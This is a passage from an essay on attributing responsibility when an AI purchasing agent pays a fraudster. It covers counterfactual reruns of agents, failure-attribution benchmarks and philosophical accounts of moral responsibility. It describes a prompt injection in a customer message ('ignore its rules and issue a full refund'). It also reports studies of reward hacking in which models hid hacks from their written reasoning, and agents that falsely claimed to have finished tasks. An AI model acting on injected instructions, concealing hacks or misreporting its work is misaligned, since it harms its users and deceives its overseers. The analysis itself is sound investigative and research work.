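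There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group who had counted triangles. The measure predicted the participants' judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right answer. It is therefore a reasonable description of how people share out responsibility in groups, but people can be wrong about who deserves it.

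### Why investigators need to rerun the agent

So far we have stipulated what would have happened in the invented case without each factor. Investigators of a real payment would have to find this out, and they might start by reading the agent's transcript or asking a language model to read it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader who labels a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. Few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, and depending on the classifier, only one or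 three of them restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such reruns. It can sample a decision again from the same model, force a different action, replace a tool's output, edit the message history or swap the model. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and sends a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier, though it may look like the step to blame.

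To reconstruct what the agent was working from, the clinic would need to have kept the agent's prompt, the descriptions of its tools, the full message history and every tool output. It would also need the exact versions of the model and the vendor's software, the settings and the state of the supplier's record. Many of these change without anyone at the clinic touching them. If the developer has since replaced the model, a faithful rerun may no longer be possible.

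To test whether the forged notices mattered, investigators must also start the rerun before the agent saved the fraudster's bank details. If they start later, the agent may well pay the fraudster again even with both notices removed from its history, because those details are still on record. The rerun should use a simulated payment tool, since a real one could cost the clinic another €48,000.

The same text can affect a model differently depending on where it appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Investigators should test the e-mail and the portal message separately, because two identical notices may not have been equally persuasive.

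### Why one rerun is weak evidence

A language model usually produces its output by sampling, drawing each piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same agent in the same situation may pay on one run and refuse on the next. This randomness is hard to remove. Shah notes that the output of models on shared servers can vary even at the setting meant to make it repeatable, partly because it depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did reproduce its output exactly.

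Suppose investigators want to know whether the clinic's agent would also have paid under an earlier version of the model. They run each version 100 times from the same starting point. The current version pays 90 times and the earlier one 60 times, a difference of 30 percentage points. The true difference is probably between about 19 and 41 points. With only ten runs of each and the same proportions, the range would be roughly −6 to 66 points, so they could not rule out that the version made no difference. If they had run the earlier version only once, it would probably have paid, and they might have concluded that the change of model was irrelevant.

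A difference in probability still does not show what made the difference in a particular case. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the insecticide made the difference is one in three, because ten of every thirty such colds would not have occurred without it. The chance that the change of model version made the difference to this payment is also one in three, (90 − 60)/90, assuming that the newer version never refuses a payment the older one would have made. There is then a two-in-three chance that the older version would have made the payment too.

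Redrawing one decision also redraws everything the agent does afterwards. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter, because redrawing it gives a later, decisive step another chance to come out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redrawing still clearly changes the result, after which the agent was committed to that result.

When a failure needs two mistakes together, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Shah handles this with the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing up a joint result. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average difference it makes. In a test with two equally necessary mistakes, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases like this one, where the right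 answer was known in advance.

The Shapley value gives the switched-off check a share of 2/3 and each of the two notices 1/6. These shares depend on which causes are listed, even though they add up to 1 and so look fair. Adding the approval threshold as a fourth factor, and assuming that a reviewer would have caught the forgery, lowers the check's share to 5/12. The vendor could therefore reduce its apparent share by persuading the investigators to list more causes.

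The restored copy of the agent must also behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a set of agent tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure to remove its randomness. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every discrepancy.

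None of these discrepancies changed a task's final result, and the experiment could not show how a language model would have reacted to them. Still, the experiment suggests an easy precaution. Before changing anything, investigators can rerun the agent and check that the rerun matches the original.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Reruns are expensive, and a long run may contain hundreds of steps an investigator could test. Researchers have therefore tried to find the decisive step from the record alone, mostly in systems where several language-model agents divide a task.

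The 2025 Who&When benchmark made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs, of which 126 average about nine steps and 58 average about 52. A method has to name the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run, and the agent that took it. Experts chose the right answers by discussing each run until they agreed, not by rerunning it. According to Shah, the best methods at first found the exact step only about 14% of the time.

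The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) does much better. It starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent handed work to another or where the same figures and phrases recur. A language model then examines a selection of steps instead of the whole record. Luo and colleagues also reran ten other methods under the same conditions, and theirs found the exact step most often. Replacing its small model with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no difference on Who&When (46.2% instead of 46.7%).

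*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The method then uses a language model to judge whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't run anything to test that judgement.

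In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to compare the words and word fragments in each step. They tested it partly on failures from *Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error.

| Method | Failures tested | Help given | Exact step found | Right agent found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
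| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | Correct answers to the tasks | 46.7% | 66.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | None | 23.6% | 52.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 short runs | None | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 longer runs | None | 32.8% | 74.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 inserted errors | Training on labelled failures | 90.9% | 85.1% (average across systems) |
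| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | Training on labelled failures | 27.1% | Not tested |
| Duan and colleagues | CatchBench, 126 natural failures | Training on labelled failures | 37.5% | Not tested |

The 90.9% figure is probably better evidence about inserted errors than about natural ones. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in each step, their method still found the right step 86.8% of the time, so it may be detecting the style of an insertion more than the mistake itself. On systems absent from its training data, its overall accuracy was 49.0%, slightly worse than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

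Researchers know exactly what they changed when they insert an error, but for natural failures they have to rely on expert judgement, and experts can reasonably disagree about which of several connected mistakes was decisive. Some of the apparent errors in the table may therefore be defensible answers. Still, a method that finds the exact step in fewer than half of natural failures in most tests, and in about a quarter of long ones, is too unreliable to establish what caused a particular loss. It is more useful for choosing what to rerun, since on CatchBench the three steps ranked highest by Duan and colleagues' method included the labelled one 77.8% of the time.

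These tests also cover only the recorded run. A perfect method might identify the step at which the clinic's agent accepted the new bank details, but it could not identify the vendor's update nine days earlier or the clinic's choice of threshold, because neither is a step in the run. An investigator who relied only on such a method would therefore always find a cause inside the agent.

### Promise theory

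A rival approach locates responsibility where one party accepts something from another. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) bases this approach on promise theory, which he and others first used to model software that manages computers. A promise here is any signal of what something intends or is able to do, so even a door handle promises to open a door. The theory's central rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour.

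Burgess concludes from this that responsibility lies with the receiver, because a sender can only offer and the receiver decides whether to accept. He calls this the Downstream Principle and compares it to a game of catch, in which the catcher, not the thrower, determines whether the ball is caught.

In Burgess's account of an AI agent, the language model is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The agent, meaning the software around the model, is responsible for acting on the response, even when the model's advice is bad, and for deciding whether to rely on its tools' output. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

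In the clinic case, Burgess's approach points away from the fraudster and the vendor, because the agent accepted the forged notice the fraudster offered and the clinic ran the update the vendor offered. The approach helps by drawing attention to each point where someone could have refused, since those are good places for a safeguard. It also discourages the clinic from treating the model's output as an order that its agent had to follow.

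A principle that places responsibility on whoever accepted an offer is incomplete as an account of causation, because it leaves out whoever made the offer. Applied strictly, it would hold every victim of fraud responsible for the fraud. By the but-for test, the vendor's release of the update and the clinic's acceptance of it were both causes. In the structural model, each scores 1, provided the clinic could have declined the update. If the update installed itself, or if its notes did not mention the check, the clinic had no real opportunity to refuse.

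Burgess applies the Downstream Principle less strictly than that. He leaves providers responsible for serious bugs, and he allows that negligence in making an offer can shift blame as much as negligence in accepting one. He also expects that investigators will rarely find a single culprit and will usually have to compromise. But these qualifications depend on standards of care that the principle does not supply. He goes further and suggests that responsibility could extend to the AI agent itself when tracing it back to people becomes impractical. This would let investigators stop tracing responsibility without establishing what caused the payment.

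Promise theory is more convincing as a way of recording what each party undertook to do. Burgess thinks investigators can still locate the source of a behaviour if they can establish the relevant promises in enough detail. For the clinic, that would mean keeping dated copies of the vendor's description of the check, the notes for each update and the terms the clinic accepted. A rerun can show that the payment depended on the check, but investigators would need these documents to find out whether the vendor had promised to keep the check on.

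## Moral responsibility: control, knowledge and reasons

### Control and knowledge

Even if reruns and release records show that the vendor's update was a cause of the €48,000 payment, that alone doesn't make anyone at the vendor blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. She may not be morally responsible for the explosion if she had no reason to expect it.

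Most accounts of moral responsibility add two conditions to causation. The control condition requires that a person had a suitable kind of control over what she did and its consequences. The knowledge condition requires that she knew the relevant facts or could have found them out. The woman at the switch controlled her hand but fails the knowledge condition. A passenger who sees that the driver has fallen asleep, and can't reach the wheel, meets the knowledge condition but not the control condition.

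Philosophers disagree about what kind of control a responsible person needs. A traditional answer is that she must have been able to do something else. Frankfurt attacked this answer in 1969 with an example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and can take over Jones's decision-making if Jones seems about to refuse. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black needs some sign of what Jones is going to do. If the sign guarantees the action, prior causes determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the action, Jones could have done otherwise.

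Philosophers who side with Frankfurt tend to look at how the action came about. On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person has the control that responsibility requires if she acts from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. A clerk who would have held back the payment on hearing that the supplier had never changed banks has this control, but someone with an overwhelming compulsion to press "approve" does not. On this account, an AI agent would not lack control merely because its output follows from its program, but it would matter whether reasons affect what it does.

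A person may also lack control or knowledge at the crucial moment because of something she did earlier. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the storm came, but he chose to start drinking. Philosophers trace his responsibility back to that choice and call this approach tracing. An employee who deletes update notes unread can't easily plead ignorance of their contents. Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly where the earlier choice might lead when making it.

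### Three kinds of moral responsibility

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that ordinary moral practice contains three kinds of responsibility, and each requires a different ability.

An attitude or action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she cares about. Shoemaker's example is the mother of a serial killer, who still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. He thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify caring for him, but her caring still reveals something about who she is. Attributability requires only that a person has commitments of her own that explain her behaviour. Others respond to what is attributable to a person by judging her character, for example by calling her generous or cruel.

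Answerability requires the judgement to weigh reasons, because others assess an answerable person by the reasons she takes to justify what she did. Accountability also requires her to recognise what other people can demand of her, because they may sanction her if she flouts those demands, with anything from open resentment to physical punishment. Shoemaker's hard case is the psychopath, who may be good at working out how to get what he wants but seems unable to treat another person's demand as a reason.

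Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George misses Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary until she gives up hoping for anything better. In the other, she finds out that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. On Shoemaker's account, George is answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs.

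In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgements about what counts as a reason for what, so it makes sense to ask them to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause.

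Smith suspects that the killer's mother does have reasons, to do with the life she shared with her son. If she had put him up for adoption at birth, she would hardly feel the same. Smith concedes that neither side can prove this, and so turns to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder explains much of what they do, which should be enough for attributability. But nobody calls a woman a coward for staying indoors out of a fear of contamination. Smith concludes that people reserve words like "coward" for those they could ask to defend their judgements.

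Smith's reply about George is simpler. If Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations, her anger can't have given George a new kind of responsibility, because he has done exactly what he did before. The affairs deserve a stronger response because they are worse.

This is convincing about George, who has the same abilities in both stories, but less so about a psychopath, who may have one ability without the other. An AI agent could be in a similar position. Someone who agrees with Smith that only answerability counts as "responsibility" should still ask separately whether an agent has stable commitments, whether it can weigh reasons, and whether it can recognise a demand from someone it has harmed.

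### Answerability in philosophy and in office

Smith uses "answerability" for a relation between a person and her own judgements, which doesn't depend on anyone having the right to question her. If a clinic employee privately thinks that cheating large suppliers is harmless, he is answerable for that attitude in Smith's sense, even though no court or auditor has the right to ask him about it.

A person can have a legal or institutional duty to answer without any such relation. A minister, for example, must account for a civil servant's mistake because of the office she holds. To show that someone was answerable for the payment in Smith's sense, an investigator would need evidence of what that person took to be a good reason at the time.

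Even philosophers use "attributable" and related terms in different senses. Porter and colleagues call an act "attributable" to someone if that person can fairly be asked why they did it. This is closer to Smith's answerability than to Shoemaker's attributability.

### Whether an AI agent could be a moral agent

In 2021, the philosopher Christian List made one of the strongest cases that AI systems could be moral agents, by comparing them with companies. Many people think a company can deserve blame even though it has no feelings. For List, an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements about its options, has the information it needs to do so, and has enough control to act on those judgements. None of these conditions requires consciousness, so an AI system could in principle meet them.

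Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had defended a weaker claim in 2004. They counted an artificial system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own, adapts, and can do moral good or harm through its actions. But they separated moral agency from responsibility, and would modify or remove a harmful system without blaming it.

Carissa Véliz argued the opposite side in 2021, comparing algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary beings that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. She argues that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure can't really understand what it means to hurt someone, and so can't act from moral reasons. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

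Companies are a problem for both objections, because a company can't suffer either. Véliz and Sparrow could reply that a company is made up of people who can. This difference between companies and AI agents weakens List's comparison, although List thinks a company's judgements can differ from those of every member. Sparrow's argument also bears mainly on accountability, the kind of responsibility that Shoemaker ties to sanctions, and a being that nobody can punish might still be able to give reasons.

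The ability to weigh reasons is easier to test. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled ready-made ethical dilemmas well but struggled when they had to pick out the morally relevant facts from other detail. A purchasing agent faces this harder task when it receives a forged notice among hundreds of genuine ones, though newer models may do better at it. Even good results would show only that an agent's output is sensitive to moral considerations, which could also be true of Véliz's moral zombies.

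The case for treating today's agents as fully responsible is weak. They may have fairly stable dispositions, but Smith's example of obsessive-compulsive disorder suggests that a disposition can explain behaviour without making anyone responsible for it. Some evidence suggests that agents can respond to reasons, but there is no accepted evidence that a person's demand means anything to them. How an agent acquired its dispositions raises a further difficulty, which is a matter of historical responsibility.

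### The responsibility gap

If the agent isn't responsible, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, for which the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual marks the boundary because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do.

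Learning machines don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program the lift to do this and could not have predicted it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over its behaviour.
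2. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while it is in use.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Nobody else is in a better position to take responsibility.
5. In such cases, therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias implies the fourth step by considering only makers, operators and "nobody". He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, and he thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

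The argument no longer depends on the claim about learning in use. Many current agents run on a model that doesn't change between updates, but people still can't predict everything these agents will do, because nobody wrote a rule for each situation and the model's output is partly random.

The inference from unpredictability to lack of control is more doubtful. The lift's maker can't foresee which executive will miss which meeting, but it can foresee that the lift will sometimes strand someone, since errors are, as Matthias says, unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The dispute is over whether responsibility for selling a risky lift extends to the missed meeting.

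Porter and colleagues' search for everyone with a relevant role would also lead to the people who handed a task to a machine. This is a form of tracing. It works well if those people ignored an obvious risk, as a clinic would if it let an agent pay new accounts without any check. It doesn't work if everyone took reasonable care in designing and deploying the machine, because there is then no earlier fault to find.

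Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies the gap more directly, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can expand to include new kinds of technology. People already scold and correct machines, but it is hard to say what this achieves. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick held that the responsible party is whoever punishment or reward can usefully influence. By that standard, a model that developers train with rewards would count as responsible almost automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports R. Jay Wallace's objection to such theories, which is that blame responds to what a particular individual did wrong, whereas influence is aimed at future behavior. If the vendor retrained the agent after the fraud, the next supplier would be safer, but the clinic would still have no explanation and no one to resent.

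### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener accepts that careful people can cause harm through AI, but holds that someone is still responsible. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver was not negligent and doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the parents can require him to explain what happened, describe the care he took and acknowledge his part in it.

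Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if he caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if he did not break that obligation. He can still avoid blame by giving a good account of his conduct.

Kiener supports this view with Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today, for example, should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver did everything his obligation required, but his precautions were meant to keep people safe, and someone has died. The next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

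Shoemaker would disagree, because the death reflects no judgement of the driver's that he could reconsider. One could also object that callousness doesn't establish answerability, since a passenger in the lorry who walked away whistling would also be callous but not answerable for the death. Kiener can fairly reply that the parents could expect sympathy from the passenger but could not ask him how carefully he had driven.

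When AI causes harm, many people may be answerable for it. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up on a clear road, but it sometimes misclassifies a gap in fog as clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip in the wet. The car speeds up in fog and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for the crash, and that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, or mean that others should answer first, but it doesn't remove the duty.

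By the same reasoning, if the agent itself turned out to be morally responsible, the people around it would be no less responsible.

Kiener therefore thinks the real problem is that too many people are responsible. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may all have contributed to a crash and had a duty to guard against it. Questioning all of them would be impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone can help by voluntarily taking responsibility, because others can then fairly hold that person answerable.

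Whether this closes Matthias's gap depends on which half of his definition we use. For Matthias, a responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment. Kiener finds many people who can explain themselves, but perhaps nobody it would be fair to resent. He replies that a lack of people to blame is a gap only if we need someone to blame, and that it is unclear why anyone would need this once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. If their answers reveal a fault, blame can follow. His reply seems right for real accidents, since wanting someone to blame is not evidence that anyone deserves it. It is less reassuring if a company can meet the demand for answers with a polished statement that nobody checks.

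Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply strict answerability to the principals of AI agents. Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each one without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can decide in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should consider and when it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she can inspect what it did and revise those instructions.

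Suppose she does all this well, and the agent still leaks a colleague's confidential draft, though nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested it would. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. She had none at the time, because she could not have foreseen the leak. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks. People take precautions because of the reasons against a harm, so taking them is already a response to those reasons. She therefore owes the colleague an answer even though she was not at fault, and even if she can't reconstruct what the agent took into account.

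She might justify the agent's conduct or offer an excuse for her own. If she had given it careless instructions or never read its logs, she could be to blame. If she had been careful but the software failed to keep the agent within her instructions, its provider would have to answer for that failure. She and the provider might both be fully answerable.

The argument is weakest where it relies on her earlier opportunity to take precautions, because some harms would have happened whatever precautions she took. A critic could say that a chance to take precautions that would have made no difference is hardly a chance to respond to the reasons against this harm. Baum and colleagues therefore need Kiener's further claim that a duty to guard against something includes a duty to give an account when it happens anyway. Readers who accept that claim about the lorry driver will probably accept it in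 her case.

Baum and colleagues recognise that an organisation could produce instructions and inspection reports that give only an appearance of control. They also limit their account to a single human principal and say it would need further work to cover institutions, so it doesn't apply directly to the clinic, though it may apply to the manager who set the agent's limits.

### Evidence, and what an agent's written reasons are worth

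To apply any of these accounts, investigators need evidence of control, knowledge and reasons. It takes different forms for people and for an agent.

| Condition | People at the vendor and the clinic | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Authority to delay or reverse the update, or to change the approval threshold, and time to do so | Its permissions and tools; reruns that test whether a good reason to refuse ever leads it to refuse |
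| Knowledge | Warnings, test results and e-mails from before the payment; what a careful person in the same job would have checked | Its message history and tool outputs, including any sign that the check was off |
| Reasons | What they wrote and told colleagues at the time, how they handled similar cases, their answers to questions | Reruns that change one consideration at a time; measurements of the model's internal activity; its written reasoning, with caution |

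The caution is necessary because a model's written reasoning may leave out what affected its answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the right answer to their questions, then checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, did so only 25% of the time.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

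During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

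If the number of hacks rose by roughly 26%, then 100 hacks at the start would have become about 126 by the end, and the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly reported a great improvement.

This was a small run that did not produce a model for release, and Google cites it as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned most of its hacks. An admission in an agent's reasoning is therefore still useful, but its absence is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

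People also misreport their reasons. Smith discusses work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that people often invent justifications for moral reactions they have already had. She adds that someone may sincerely believe in equality and still treat a job applicant's race as a reason not to hire her. Investigators of human conduct therefore compare what people claim with what they did, and investigators of an agent should do the same. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported finishing a task when the system's records showed that they had not.

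Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal in a model's internal activity that accompanies reward hacking, and small programs, called probes, that detect it. Probes could reveal a hack that the model's written reasoning leaves out. But the finding does not fully support the title, because a signal can accompany an act without being the kind of knowledge that makes a person responsible. A clinic that buys its agent from a vendor may also have no access to the model's internal activity.

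Reruns are more practical. Baum and colleagues define a system as tracking a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. To test this, investigators could restore the clinic's agent to the point before it read the notices and add an obvious sign of forgery, such as a misspelt supplier name. In other reruns, they could tell it that the check was off. If it paid just as often in both, neither consideration made a difference, regardless of what it wrote. If it usually refused, it would have shown some of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require for control, though Véliz could still deny that it understood why fraud is wrong.

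### The vendor, the clinic and the absent owner

The vendor had control, since it chose when to release the update and had nine days to withdraw it. It is harder to settle whether anyone there met the knowledge condition. Suppose one engineer knew the update removed an old setting, and a support worker knew some customers' checks depended on that setting, but neither knew both facts. Then nobody at the vendor knew the update was dangerous. On Porter and colleagues' cautious view, which reduces a company's moral agency to that of its members, the best candidate for blame would be someone who should have brought the two facts together, such as a manager who had cancelled the usual review. On List's view, the vendor itself could be to blame for acting without putting together what its staff knew.

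The case would be much simpler if the engineer had reported the danger in writing and the manager had released the update anyway to meet a deadline. The manager would have had both control and knowledge, and the decision would reflect a judgement that the deadline mattered more than the risk. Smith thinks people are answerable for judgements of this kind.

At the clinic, whoever set the €50,000 threshold controlled it and knew that nobody would see smaller payments. They could also foresee forged notices, since the agent had a check designed to catch them. Trust in the check and a lack of staff time may excuse some of this, but a change of bank details is a warning sign at any amount, so the clinic could have required approval for every first payment to a new account. If a careful manager would have thought of this, Baum and colleagues would treat the omission as a fault in the agent's instructions.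 If not, the manager may still owe the supplier an explanation but doesn't deserve blame.

The case for blaming the named owner is the weakest. The owner's leave made no difference to the payment, and on the day the owner neither controlled the payment nor knew about it. Being on leave also doesn't show that the owner thought fraud unimportant. Kiener's account doesn't make the owner answerable for the payment either, because it requires a contribution to the harm as well as a duty to guard against it.

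The timing of the owner's leave could change this. If it began several days after the update, the owner may have had the vendor's notes, and reading them may have been part of the job. If the notes clearly said that the check was off, the owner could have asked the vendor to restore it before the forged notices arrived. Failing to read them would then have contributed to the loss, and the owner would need a good excuse. If the leave began before the update, the same reasoning applies instead to any deputy.

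## Historical responsibility: how the agent was formed and who bears the past

Suppose reruns show that the clinic's agent acts on almost any notice that appears to come from a supplier. The agent did not choose this tendency, which came from the developer's training, the vendor's design or both. Some philosophers think that such a history affects whether the agent itself could ever be responsible. There is also a separate question of who should now bear the consequences of other people's earlier choices, which arises even if the agent is only a tool.

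### Ann, Beth and the dean

In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele described the best-known thought experiment about how an agent is formed. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but can't persuade her. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

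Mele thinks Ann governs herself and Beth does not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way.

Frankfurt disagreed, because he thought responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view through two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One is happy to have this desire, while the other wishes it would not move him. For Frankfurt, the willing addict acts freely in a way that the unwilling one doesn't, because he endorses the desire he acts on. Beth also endorses the desire she acts on, and Frankfurt accepted the implication that it doesn't matter how she came to have it.

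The obvious objection is that the brainwashers gave Beth the endorsement along with the desires. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the process behind Beth's actions is not her own, because a person makes such a process her own by taking responsibility for it. Roughly, she must see that her choices make a difference in the world, accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for them, and base both beliefs on evidence from her own experience. Most people do this as they grow up. Beth did it for her old way of making decisions, but not for the one the dean installed.

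Someone who sides with Frankfurt can insist that Beth is as responsible as Ann, since nobody fully controls how they acquire their values. But the same premise can also be used to argue that neither is responsible. Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum whose reasoning leads him to commit murder. In one version, neuroscientists steer his reasoning with a radio-like device. In another, they programmed him in advance, and in a third, his culture shaped him. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between these versions and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them.

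Fischer thinks steering Plum differs from programming him from the start. In the second case, the scientists override nothing, so Plum's way of reasoning can still be his own. A developer who trains a model from scratch also overrides no earlier values. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, looks more like what the dean did to Beth, but only if the existing model already had values of its own.

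### Whether a designed agent can be responsible

Many arguments against the responsibility of machines identify an ability that machines lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), avoid this exchange. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the capacity to reflect on their own values. They then use Mele's work to argue that such robots might still not be responsible:

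1. A person is responsible for acting on a value only if she has it authentically.
2. She doesn't have it authentically if something other than her own choices compelled her to have it, so that she can't get rid of it or even work towards getting rid of it.
3. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. Its designers supply one, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour.
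4. The robot can't get rid of that objective.
5. It is therefore not responsible for actions rooted in that objective.

Learning from experience doesn't help the robot, because the original objective guides what it learns.

People don't choose their genes or upbringing either, so the argument seems to threaten human responsibility as well. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influence doesn't undermine responsibility by itself, and that only some kinds of influence do. Many philosophers would accept the first claim. *Can AI systems have free will?* cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism.

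To show that people can escape their upbringing, Hakli and Mäkelä describe the son of a tyrannical soldier. He takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a few years he begins to question those values and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot.

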